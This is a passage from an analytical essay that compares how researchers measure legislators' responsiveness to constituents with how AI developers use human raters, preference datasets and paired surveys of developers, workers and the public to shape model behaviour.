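2. One group saw four endings to a sentence about having, in the past year, "developed a new perspective" on a policy before Congress after speaking with someone. The endings were a representative of a business, a representative of a union, a staffer from the other party and a staffer from their own party.
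3. The second group saw the same four endings and a fifth, which was a group that had given campaign contributions to their member.
4. Everyone reported only how many of the statements were true of them, not which ones.

A staffer who answers "three" doesn't reveal which three statements they agree with. Because the lists were assigned at random, the four shared statements should add about the same amount to both groups' averages, and any difference should come from the fifth. The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, and the difference before rounding was 0.454, so an estimated 45% of staffers agreed with the statement about contributors.

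The researchers say this shows that about 45% of senior staffers changed their opinion about legislation after a group contributed to their member. That claim is stronger than the statement staffers saw, because a new perspective may be only a better argument for an opinion they already held, and the conversation might have happened without any money.

The estimate is also very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.27 and a 95% confidence interval from below zero to about 98%. It may be too low as well. A staffer for whom all five statements are true has to answer "five", which reveals that the sensitive statement is true of her. The average on the four-item list was 2.84, so most or all of the statements were probably true for several staffers, and some of them may have answered "four" to avoid revealing this.

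In a second experiment, the researchers asked the same staffers to imagine receiving letters about a bill and varied who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of staffers considered the letters very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. The figure was 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a non-profit citizens' group. Between 17 and 36 staffers saw each version, and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, this experiment is better evidence than the list experiment of how an interest group might change an office's beliefs about public opinion.

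### Asking officials who influences them

A researcher could ask officials directly which people's opinions affect their decisions. More than 80% of the staffers in the 2016 survey rated constituents' opinions or messages as extremely or very important to the advice they gave. The political scientist John Kingdon had earlier asked members of Congress to explain particular votes and counted whom they mentioned without prompting. Bartels reports that they mentioned fellow members in 40% of cases, constituents in 37%, interest groups in 31% and the administration in 25%.

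These percentages are not shares of influence. They add up to more than 100% because a member can mention several people, and a mention doesn't show that the vote would otherwise have been different. Members may name people who already agreed with them, and may leave out an influence so familiar that they no longer notice it, such as a local industry that no member from the district would think of opposing.

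Most of the staffers said that constituents' opinions mattered a great deal, but most were badly wrong about what those opinions were. They may have been sincere, but in that case their beliefs about public opinion guided their advice, and whoever shaped those beliefs had some of the influence that the staffers credited to constituents.

People are less tempted to make themselves look good when they answer questions about others. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also asked staffers what arguments other offices used to try to persuade them, and the answers broadly matched what staffers said about themselves. But this measures the arguments' reputation. An office may stress constituent opinion because everyone in Congress believes it works.

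Comparisons between groups are probably the most useful part of such surveys. Among Democratic staffers, 49% rated information from unions as extremely or very important, compared with 7% of Republican staffers. Politeness or pride could inflate both figures, but would be unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Sending legislators their own districts' opinions

An experiment can show whether information about the public changes legislators' votes. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals before a special legislative session in the summer of 2008 (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, 2011). They reached about 150 people for each of the state's 70 House districts, compared with 13 per district in 1958. They then sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results from their own districts.

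Legislators who received their district's figures sided with their constituents far more often than the rest. The figures went to a randomly chosen half of the legislators, so a shared background or party should have been about equally common in both halves and can't easily explain the difference.

The experiment changed what legislators knew without changing what their constituents wanted. It is still relevant to influence because the figures legislators received differed by district. If a district's constituents had wanted something different, their legislator would have received a different figure and, judging by the results, might well have voted differently. The equivalent test for an AI system is to change the preferences it is trained on and see whether its behaviour changes.

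New Mexico has only 112 legislators, so each group had at most 56. If about half of votes normally matched district opinion, a comparison of two groups that size on a single vote would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so it could detect a large effect but not measure it precisely. The experiment also covered only one state and one short session on spending, where legislators may have had little other information about public opinion. On abortion or guns, they would probably have had firmer beliefs about what their districts wanted and stronger opinions of their own.

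Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, pointed out that the original analysis did not account for legislators who received results sharing them with colleagues who hadn't. If those colleagues voted accordingly, the two groups would behave more alike, and comparing them would understate the effect.

Butler and Nickerson concluded that legislators want to be more responsive than they are, and that they can be if they have solid information. Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, concluded after a field experiment of his own that most state legislators don't care about learning public opinion and misperceive it for that reason. Both could be right, because a legislator who never looks for polls might still use one that arrives just before a vote. In that case, the New Mexico result shows what information can do when someone else pays for it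 and delivers it, but is weaker evidence of how legislators behave the rest of the time.

### Equal influence or satisfied preferences

Even if researchers could measure both influence and congruence well, they would still have to decide which one democracy requires. Bartels discusses the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who argues that it requires influence.

Kolodny rejects the idea that each of us has an interest in getting the policies we prefer simply because we prefer them. Bartels connects this with Hanna Pitkin's older view that a representative's job is to act in constituents' interests, and that their wishes matter because they are usually a good guide to those interests. If wishes matter only as a guide, satisfying them has no value in itself, and we can conclude little from a high congruence score without evidence that people wanted what was good for them.

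According to Kolodny, justice requires that everyone subject to the state's power have "as much opportunity as any other individual for informed, autonomous influence" over its use. He argues that people with less influence than others are treated as inferiors, or seem to be, even if they like the resulting policies.

Bartels mentions, but does not develop, the obvious reply that people want a political system to give them what they want. An example adapted from one of his shows why this reply is hard to dismiss. Suppose 70% of citizens always disagree with the other 30%. Under majority rule, every vote counts equally, and the minority loses every time. If the state instead picked a citizen at random to make each decision, everyone would still have an equal chance to influence policy, but the minority would get its way 30% of the time. A member of the minority has a good reason to prefer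 the lottery, and that reason doesn't seem to be equal influence, since she has it under both systems.

Kolodny's defenders could answer that the minority voter values the chance to decide something herself, which majority rule never gives her in practice. That seems partly right, but she would presumably also be pleased if another member of the minority won the draw, even though she would have decided nothing. More plausibly, people care both about deciding and about getting the outcome they want.

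A benevolent ruler who gave everyone what they wanted would achieve perfect congruence, but many people would still object to having no say. Kolodny's standard concerns the opportunity for influence, which is harder to measure than influence itself. A low regression slope for poor citizens could mean that officials ignore them, or that fewer of them try to be heard, perhaps because they expect officials to ignore them.

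The experiment with letters shows how influence can be unequal even when votes are equal. If staffers treat employees' letters as representative of opinion in the district, a company that organises its workers to write has more influence than the same number of people writing on their own. This would be unfair by Kolodny's standard even if the resulting bill was popular.

### Who answers

Miller and Stokes interviewed 88% of the candidates they selected. Response rates were lower in Broockman and Skovron's 2014 survey (20.8%), the Canadian surveys (20 to 25%), and the survey of congressional staff (9.6%). Some congressional offices forbid staff to take part in surveys, though a few staffers made an exception for this survey because it was academic and confidential.

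The people who answered looked much like those who didn't. In 2014 they came from similar districts and similar kinds of legislature, although Democrats and people not yet in office were slightly more likely to respond. Among congressional staff, 54% of respondents worked for Democrats, compared with 43% of all senior staffers. But researchers can't compare the two groups' knowledge of public opinion, because they can't observe it for people who didn't answer. Politicians who agree to a survey about public opinion may well know more about it than the rest, but the response rate alone leaves room for a much smaller average error. In the implausible case that all the candidates who ignored the 2014 survey knew their districts perfectly, the average error on background checks would have been about 7 points, not 36.

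It can also be unclear who filled in the questionnaire. A busy legislator may hand it to an aide, whose guess is then recorded as the legislator's own. Broockman and Skovron's online survey ended unless the respondent confirmed being the candidate, and they sent surveys to home addresses and personal e-mail accounts where they could. The 610 people who returned paper copies saw only a printed warning. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues avoided this problem by asking staffers for their own perceptions, but their results can't show whether the members they worked for were equally mistaken.

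Officials may also misreport what they believe. A politician who votes against his district has a reason to claim that the district agrees with him. But many of the politicians surveyed in 2014 admitted that their party's position was unpopular where they were running, and Democrats had nothing obvious to gain from overstating how conservative their voters were. Misreporting is therefore unlikely to explain the conservative lean in officials' estimates, though it could explain some of what looks like projection.

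A list experiment protects respondents but makes estimates less precise, which is a problem when the population is small. If 101 staffers were asked directly and 45% said yes, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, compared with 27 for the list experiment. Matching that precision with a list experiment would take about 3,000 people, roughly thirty times as many, and there were only about 1,050 senior staffers.

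## Raters standing in for users in AI training

AI developers, like legislators, have to find out what many people want, and they rarely ask those people directly. They usually hire raters to compare a model's answers, then train the model on the raters' choices. What those choices measure depends on the raters' instructions.

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a well-paid job for one she would enjoy more. A rater compares two answers, one that advises her to leave and one that sets out points on each side without giving advice. Under the developer's written guidelines, a model should not push people towards personal decisions. A rater who prefers the advice will still pick the balanced answer if he follows the guidelines, but he would have picked the advice if the developer had asked only for his own preference.

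Suppose that 90 of 100 raters choose the balanced answer when they follow the guidelines, but only 40 choose it when they give their own opinion. The 90% reflects how clearly the developer wrote the guidelines and how carefully the raters applied them, while the 40% reflects what these raters like. A developer could bring the 40% closer to the share of users who prefer the balanced answer by recruiting raters who resemble users, but this would change the 90% very little, because guidelines reflect the preferences of the people who wrote them.

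The people who write guidelines for raters may misjudge what users want, but guidelines can account for harms and errors that personal preference may miss. For example, a user may like an answer that helps them harass a neighbour, who has no say in the rating. A guideline can require raters to mark that answer down. It can also require them to check facts, which may lead them to reject an answer they would otherwise have liked.

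### OpenAI's forty labellers

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is one of the best-documented early examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, to follow instructions. OpenAI used a screening test to choose 40 contractors, called labellers, who wrote examples of good answers and then ranked the model's answers. Most of the requests came from customers who had been trying earlier versions on OpenAI's website, but the labellers decided what counted as a good reply.

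The labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. These tests used requests from customers whose data wasn't used in training, so they were a good check that the model could handle new requests. They don't show that those customers would have made the same choices as the labellers.

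Labellers who had produced training data agreed with one another about which answer was better 72.6% of the time, and a second group who had produced none agreed 77.3% of the time. The second group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first, so this preference didn't depend on the tastes of the original 40 labellers. But OpenAI was paying both groups to rate answers.

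OpenAI's selection process for labellers also favoured agreement with its researchers. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical study of how OpenAI built InstructGPT, quotes the researchers describing how they labelled some material for sensitivity themselves and then measured "agreement between us and labelers". OpenAI found the contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, trained them and wrote detailed instructions for each task. If applicants who agree with the researchers are more likely to be hired, some of their later agreement with the researchers and with one another comes from the hiring. A senator would get a similar result by polling only constituents who had passed a test of agreement with her staff.

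For comparison, researchers on an earlier text summarisation project agreed with one another 73% of the time. This suggests the labellers were about as consistent as experts, although the task was different. The figure doesn't measure how often the labellers agreed with the researchers.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", not to broader human values.

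### What agreement statistics measure

An agreement rate of 72.6% is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If chance agreement was 50%, the labellers' 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about .45.

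Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is much more common than the other. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) compares two programs that Cisco, an American technology company, was considering for a workplace chatbot. Each program flagged questions that were too controversial to pass on to the chatbot. On 7,795 test questions, both let 6,720 through and both flagged 64, so they agreed on 87%. But one program flagged 1% of the questions and the other 13%. Flagging at random at those rates would produce about 86% agreement, so kappa is only .09.

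Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, including when each rater sees only some of the items. It compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree if someone shuffled all their ratings and paired them up at random:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The invented example below has two raters who each judge ten answers as acceptable or unacceptable.

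| | Both accept | They disagree | Both reject | Percentage agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 80% | .62 |
| Set 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 80% | −.06 |

In set 1, half of the 20 ratings are "acceptable", and random pairs of ratings would disagree 53% of the time. The raters disagreed only 20% of the time, so alpha is 1 − .20/.53, or .62. In set 2, 18 of the 20 ratings are "acceptable", and random pairs would disagree only 19% of the time. The raters disagreed slightly more often than that. They agreed 80% of the time only because both accepted nearly everything, and they never rejected the same answer.

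Even an alpha of 1 would show only that the raters agree with each other. Suppose the guidelines tell them to choose whichever answer cites more sources. Two careful raters could make the same choice in all ten pairs of answers, while users prefer the other answer in seven. More training and clearer guidelines would keep the raters' agreement high without making their choices match users' preferences any better.

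Kraus and Kroll retell a case from television research. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted programmes into categories of violence and worked hard to get their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime, which few viewers would have done.

Low agreement can also reflect either mistakes or real differences of opinion. When raters disagree about how many words an answer contains, someone has made a mistake, but when they disagree about whether a joke is offensive, each may be reporting their own view accurately. Kraus and Kroll call the first kind of disagreement noise and the second signal, and they recommend keeping the second in the data. Neither kappa nor alpha can separate them. A researcher could learn more by asking the same people to rate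 the same answers again a few weeks later, since careless raters will often contradict themselves and raters with settled opinions usually won't.

### What people say they want and what they choose

According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, most AI companies still depend heavily on human comparisons of answers, though they disclose little about how they collect them. Some of the judging has passed to AI models that apply written principles. One principle that Anthropic published in 2023 told its model to choose the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive to a non-Western audience. The model thus has to guess what billions of people would think, and nobody has to ask them. (Anthropic has also tried principles drafted with members of the American public.)

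Academic researchers have recruited much larger and more varied groups of raters and published their individual answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They first completed a survey about themselves and about how an AI model should behave, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. They chose their own topics, although the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects.

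Up to four models replied to each opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. Participants judged answers to their own questions, without guidelines on what made a reply good, so they resembled users more closely than OpenAI's labellers had. However, they were paid, and the researchers had told the models to reply in 50 words or fewer. The sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English.

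PRISM lets researchers compare what people say they want from a model with what the same people choose. In the survey, participants rated how important it was for a model to have various qualities. After each conversation, they rated how well their favourite model had shown most of those qualities and how much each had mattered to their choice. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the survey ratings and those given after conversations.

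People may know what they want even though the correlations are weak. A participant who cares a lot about factual accuracy may ask for a bedtime story, where it hardly matters. The scores also varied little. Average importance scores for factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were all between 86 and 89 out of 100, and the later ratings clustered even closer to the top. When nearly everyone gives nearly the same answer, small errors in moving a slider can hide most of a real relationship, much as sampling error did in the 1958 districts. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the design of the task and differences between models may also have contributed.

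A developer can't assume that a general survey will predict which answers people prefer. The 1,500 participants rated how much it mattered to them that a model reflect their own values. Their scores averaged 54, near the middle of the scale, but many people cared a lot and many cared very little.

### How an average hides a minority

The PRISM survey also asked participants to write, in their own words, instructions for how an AI model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common (49%), followed by friendliness and care (23%), usefulness (22%) and politeness (22%).

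Most of the 49% simply asked for facts or accuracy, but others wanted the model to present every side and let them decide, to rely on experts and reputable sources, or to report what is true even if it is unpopular. A model that sticks to expert consensus would please some of these people and seem evasive to others. A rater who only picks the better of two answers can't explain which kind of truth she had in mind.

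Some requests contradicted each other. Of the 229 people who commented on whether a model should seem human, 131 wanted it to, 76 didn't, and 22 had mixed feelings. Limits on what a model will discuss had 106 supporters and 38 opponents, some of whom called such limits censorship.

These counts are approximate, and they are better evidence that people disagree than of how many people hold each view. Two people who independently coded a tenth of the answers had an average kappa of .49, which is only moderate agreement. The answers were also short, averaging about 40 words, and people tend to write whatever is on their minds, so someone who didn't mention human-likeness may still have a strong opinion about it.

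The disagreement over human-likeness can show what happens in training. Among people with a clear view, about 63% wanted a human-like model and 37% didn't. Suppose 100 raters in those proportions compare a chatty answer with a plain one, and each chooses according to taste. A reward model usually gives each answer a score, and it predicts the chance that a rater will prefer the chatty answer as:

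chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

The gap is the chatty answer's score minus the plain answer's, and it must be about 0.53 for the reward model to predict 63%. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores. Since the chatty answer scores higher for every user, a model trained hard enough will give it almost every time, rather than 63% of the time. The minority gets the answer it dislikes in nearly every conversation, and the reward model's scores don't show that a minority exists.

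Choices between two answers also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose the same 100 raters use a slider like PRISM's.

| Raters | Chatty answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| 63 who like human-like models | 70 | 60 |
| 37 who dislike them | 20 | 80 |
| Average of all 100 | 51.5 | 67.4 |

Most raters still prefer the chatty answer, but the plain answer has the higher average rating because the minority's preference is much stronger. A developer who trained on choices would get a chatty model, and one who trained on average ratings would get a plain one. Ratings aren't necessarily the better guide, because one person's 20 may be another's 50, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, and a rater could exaggerate to get his way. Neither method allows for the simplest solution, which is to let each user choose. Many participants wanted something like this, with certain behaviour only if the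 user asked for it.

Personal preference is also a weak guide to what people want when they can't recognize false claims. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 50 of the PRISM conversations and found 12 in which the model had made factual claims. In 9 of the 12, at least one claim was wrong. In two cases, the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes. These users probably didn't want false information, but they couldn't see that it was false. Guidelines that told raters to look up the claims would have served these users better than their own ratings did.

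### Choosing between answers that are much alike

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing collections of human comparisons are limited because raters can choose only among the responses they are shown. The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, collected a larger dataset in 2025 called Community Alignment, with 3,603 raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They told raters to use only their own opinions: "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." Zhang and colleagues note that raters who supply "preferences" for AI training often follow someone else's rubric instead.

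Their comparison with two earlier collections shows how practice has changed.

| Collection | Raters | Comparisons | Not in English | Raters per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 | 169,352 | 0% | 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% | 10 or more for 2,582 requests |

The last column matters for measuring disagreement because when only one person rates each request, nobody can tell whether an unusual choice reflects the request or the rater.

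Before collecting these ratings, the researchers ran a separate survey that comes close to a paired survey of people and models. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the five countries, using samples designed to be nationally representative. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for advice on public speaking, and chose among four replies to each. Three of the replies differed in the values they expressed. In most sets, one reply favored traditional values and another secular ones, or one emphasized security and another self-expression, while a third balanced the two.

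A secular or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or security-minded choice 0. Each person's position on a dimension was the average score of their choices. The researchers then had 21 AI models reply to the same requests, and used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each reply leaned to either side of the balanced one.

People's scores spread in every direction from the middle and varied much more within countries than between them. The models' English replies fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. Zhang and colleagues report that the models matched 41% of people's scores. For each dimension, they took the lowest score any model had, then counted the people who scored at least that high on both dimensions. So 41% is the share of people whose general leanings fell in the same region as the models', not the share of replies that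 people would have liked.

The contrast probably makes people look more varied than they are. Each person made only about seven choices on each dimension, if the two dimensions had equal numbers of requests. Someone with no leaning, who picked among the three curated replies at random, would typically score about 0.15 away from the midpoint. The models answered all the requests, so luck affected their averages less. But luck can't explain why nearly all the models leaned the same way, because it would scatter them on both sides of the midpoint.

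This similarity affects training because developers usually generate the answers that raters compare by running one or more models several times. When the researchers drew four replies this way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, compared with 60% when they asked a single model to write four replies at once that represented different values.

The researchers then tested whether a rater's preferences could change a model's behaviour. They used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a rater who always chose the more traditional answer, and trained a small Llama model on its choices. GPT-4o also judged whether the trained model's answers were more traditional than the original model's. If training had changed nothing, the trained model's answers would be judged more traditional 50% of the time.

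| Answers offered to the rater | Trained model judged more traditional |
|---|---|
| Four separate replies from one model | 49% |
| PRISM's original replies from 21 models | 56% |
| Four deliberately different replies from one model | 81% |

The rater's preference was the same each time, but it had almost no influence when there was little to choose between the answers. Similarly, even well-informed voters can't change policy in an election where all the candidates agree. The experiment is good evidence about influence because the researchers controlled the rater's preference and observed the effect of training. It is weaker evidence about satisfaction because the same AI judge set the preference and marked the results, and people with traditional values might not have liked the answers it rated highly.

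### Raters compared with users

Two recent studies come closer to testing whether raters choose as users would, but neither compares the two groups directly.

In the rest of their work for Cisco, Kraus and Kroll selected 50 questions to help them decide between the two filtering programs. The stricter program had flagged these questions and the more lenient one had let them through. They recruited 86 people through Prolific, an online survey platform, and filtered them to resemble the chatbot's users, though they describe the participants as drawn from those users. They excluded six people who failed an attention check. The remaining 80 were fluent English speakers aged 21 to 80, had degrees, and lived in one of six English-speaking countries. Each participant was given ten questions and said, for each one, whether answering it would require a personal opinion or a value judgement.

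The participants agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would produce (alpha = .21). On average, however, they judged that most of the questions called for opinions or values, and Kraus and Kroll concluded that the stricter program suited users better.

That doesn't quite follow, because a person can recognise that a question calls for an opinion and still want the chatbot to answer it. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary raters, so it can't show whether recruiting people who resembled users made any difference. It used only questions that the stricter program alone had flagged, so its results don't cover the 23 that only the lenient program had flagged. The recruitment was still an improvement on hiring whoever is available if age, education and country are what make users' opinions distinctive, but using the product every day may matter more.

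The other study, *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), used votes that real people had cast on each other's answers on the websites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. The team, a different one from Community Alignment's, collected 1.17 million answers, ranked the answers to each question by votes, and divided them into four levels. They then asked AI models to write answers that would reach each level, and compared what changed from one level to the next.

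"AI preference" here means the qualities that models add when they try to attract more votes, not the preferences of raters. The models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among the real answers, those with more emotional appeal and memorable expression tended to get more votes, and explicit reasoning had a weak negative association with votes. AI models also ranked the real answers poorly. The average correlation between their rankings and the votes ranged from −.13 to .18, depending on the model. Developers who use AI models as judges should therefore not assume that the models can predict what an audience will like.

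But votes are a doubtful measure of what a chatbot's users want. The researchers acknowledge that early or prominent answers get more votes because more people see them. Ranking answers within each question only partly corrects for this. Most voters also didn't ask the question themselves, and they may prefer a different kind of answer from the person who did. For example, a woman who asks why her knee hurts may want a careful explanation, even if hundreds of strangers vote for the funniest reply.

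In a final test, 100 people compared AI answers with real ones from the websites and chose which they would like or endorse. When the AI answer had been written without special correction, they preferred it in 60% of pairs, even though such answers had the heavily reasoned style that went with fewer votes. People comparing two answers side by side for a study may reward thoroughness more than people scrolling through a website. This is unconfirmed, because nobody posted the AI answers on the websites to see how many votes they would get.

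A direct comparison would have three groups judge the same answers to the same requests: raters who follow guidelines, raters who give their own opinions, and the users who made the requests. PRISM already has the users' ratings, since its participants rated answers to their own questions. A researcher could hire the two groups of raters to judge those answers and measure how often each group's choices matched the original participants'. The choices might well differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues warn that the people in their own survey, who judged answers to requests someone else had written, might have used different criteria for their own requests. In one PRISM conversation, a participant who knew a lot about Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up. A hired rater who didn't know the subject could easily have given the invented answer a high score.

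## Surveys that pair AI developers with workers and the public

Raters choose only among the answers a developer shows them, and they often judge by standards the developer has written. So it matters whether developers want the same things from AI as the people who use it or live with its effects. Several research teams have surveyed both groups, mostly about their opinions of AI in general. In the first of two linked studies from 2026, researchers asked workers and developers how an AI system should behave in particular tasks. In the second, researchers compared the answers with news reports of what AI systems had done.

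### Opinions about AI in general

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 175 AI practitioners, 755 crowdworkers and a representative sample of 743 Americans. According to *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a later interview study of practitioners, each group prioritised twelve values, and the crowdworkers had helped to train AI models, for example by labelling data. The public and the crowdworkers emphasised safety, privacy and performance. Practitioners were more likely to emphasise fairness, inclusiveness and dignity, and rated the values as less important overall.

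The crowdworkers did much the same work as raters, yet their priorities resembled the public's. This is weak evidence that the people who write guidelines for raters are further from the public than the raters are, because people with the same priorities may still want different policies. The practitioners' lower ratings may partly reflect the group's demographic makeup, since women and Black respondents rated the values as more important than others did.

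In April 2025, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a larger comparison of experts and the public. Loakman and Lin (2026) report in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* that 56% of Pew's experts had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 17% of the public. In their own survey, the figures were 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public. The public was less optimistic in both surveys, but the gap was 39 percentage points in Pew's and 23 in Loakman and Lin's. Different samples could easily account for the difference between the gaps.

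| Survey | Practitioners or experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | 175 AI practitioners | 743 people representative of the US population |
| Pew | More than 1,000 authors of AI publications, all living in the US | More than 5,000 members of Pew's panel of US adults |
| Loakman and Lin | 76 academics and industry professionals, mostly in Europe | 212 volunteers, mostly in Europe |

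Loakman and Lin criticise Pew for relying on people who belong to a survey panel, but their own sample has a bigger problem. Pew recruits its panel mainly by drawing home addresses at random, whereas Loakman and Lin found respondents through university e-mail lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and a website where people fill in one another's surveys. People who volunteer for a survey about AI may well have stronger opinions about it than most. In addition, 30% of the "public" respondents worked in technology, though their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other public respondents. Pew's figures are therefore a better guide to what Americans think. Neither survey is a good guide to the people who decide how AI products behave, since Pew's experts were people who publish research and about two-thirds of Loakman and Lin's practitioners, before filtering, were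 academics.

The filtering removed practitioners who rated their general or technical knowledge of AI below 3 out of 5. Of those who remained, 64% opposed letting companies train models on people's material without consent, and 31% supported it. Among the public, 90% opposed it and 4% supported it. Loakman and Lin discuss this as a finding about copyrighted work, but the question concerned "publicly available data", such as social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, and did not mention copyright. Someone might object on privacy grounds to a company using their holiday photographs and have no opinion about copyright.

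These surveys record the attitudes of two groups, which are two of the four quantities in Miller and Stokes's diagram. They don't link either group to a particular product or measure what any AI system did. Even if every practitioner put privacy first, we wouldn't know how much personal data any chatbot reveals.

Loakman and Lin say that most large-scale training uses data collected in bulk, with little regard for its licences. Most of the practitioners they surveyed opposed doing this without consent, so predicting the industry's behaviour from their opinions would have given the wrong answer. The likely reason is that few of them decide what data a company uses. A survey of developers is good evidence about the source of a system's behaviour only if those developers had some control over that behaviour.

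### Workers and developers on the same tasks

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) matched workers and developers by task, because whether AI should be fast or careful depends on the job. They started with a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations as lists of tasks, such as drafting legal documents or analysing employment records. They selected tasks that people often do on a computer and that AI was likely to affect, then kept those that at least three of the surveyed workers knew very well. This left 171 tasks in 12 sectors.

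The 202 American workers and 197 developers came from Prolific, a survey platform. The developers used AI at least once a week, were not managers, and worked mainly in engineering or research. Most had jobs in software, data, IT or machine learning, so some may have used AI to build ordinary software without ever building an AI system.

Both groups rated each task on twelve pairs of opposite traits, using a five-point scale. Workers said how they would want an AI system to behave if it helped with the task, and developers said how they would design one. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratings to study failures at work and includes the wording. For one pair, a high rating meant the system should be imaginative and bring new ideas, and a low rating meant it should stay practical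 and follow familiar approaches.

This is a proper paired survey, since both groups answered comparable questions about the same tasks. But nobody asked the developers what they thought workers wanted, so the survey can't show whether a developer who disagrees with workers has misjudged their views or thinks those views are wrong.

For their main results, Ranjit and colleagues went beyond the 171 tasks and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate 10,131 tasks in 19 sectors as a worker or a developer would. For each sector, they tested whether the two sets of ratings differed, counting a difference only if it was statistically significant and the average gap was at least 0.5 points. The table gives some of the results.

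| Choice of traits | Sectors with a clear difference | Average gap in those sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward or polite | 16 | 1.62 |
| Explainable or fast | 16 | 0.68 |
| Flexible or determined | 9 | 0.74 |
| Tolerant or strict | 5 | 0.89 |
| Practical or imaginative | 2 | 0.85 |
| Precise or basic | 2 | 0.58 |
| General or personalised | 0 | – |
| Simple or insightful | 0 | – |

The largest disagreement was about politeness. Workers wanted straightforward systems, especially in manufacturing, engineering and science, while developers leaned towards polite ones. The developers' preference is surprising because the polite option was to be polite "even if that means not being fully honest". Some developers may have been thinking only of tone, and a question that separated courtesy from honesty might have shown a much smaller gap.

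The direction of one result is uncertain. Ranjit and colleagues say that workers wanted more tolerant systems than developers did, and cite gaps (workers' rating minus developers') of +1.27 points in social services and +1.07 in education. But in the wording that De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues print, a high rating means a strict system. Unless someone reversed the scores before the analysis, a positive gap would mean that workers wanted stricter systems.

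It is also unclear whether GPT-4o's ratings can stand in for people's. They differed from individual workers' ratings by about 1.1 points on average, hardly more than workers differed from one another. Adding GPT-4o to the human raters raised a measure of their consistency from .634 to .742. But when the researchers shuffled GPT-4o's ratings so they no longer matched the tasks, adding them still raised the measure by .079, about three-quarters of the original increase of .108. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on GPT-4o understanding the tasks.

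A better check was to repeat the analysis with only the human ratings of the 171 tasks. The disagreement about politeness was almost the same. Results for some other pairs changed, including "precise or basic", which is the most important pair in the study of failures.

### Adding behaviour from news reports

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues set out to measure the behaviour of AI systems, which the opinion surveys leave out. Their four-step method compares workers' preferences, developers' preferences and the behaviour of AI systems, all matched by task, so it comes closer to a complete paired design for AI than the opinion surveys do.

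1. They took all 1,256 incidents recorded up to November 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures based mostly on news reports. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, picked out 286 in which a worker or an organisation had used AI to do or manage a job.
2. GPT-5 compared each incident with the surveyed tasks and rated every task from 0 to 3. The researchers kept only the 3s, which meant that using AI for the task was the main source of the incident. This left 214 incidents and 93 tasks. An incident can involve several tasks, so the researchers counted each appearance of a task in an incident as a "task occurrence". There were 482.
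3. For each task occurrence, GPT-5 judged from the news reports whether the system had shown any of the traits and whether this had caused the incident. The researchers then checked whether the surveyed workers had preferred the opposite trait.
4. Where there was a mismatch, the researchers looked up what the surveyed developers had preferred. If the developers had also wanted the opposite of what workers wanted, the researchers attributed the mismatch to developers. If both groups had wanted the same thing, they attributed it to other causes.

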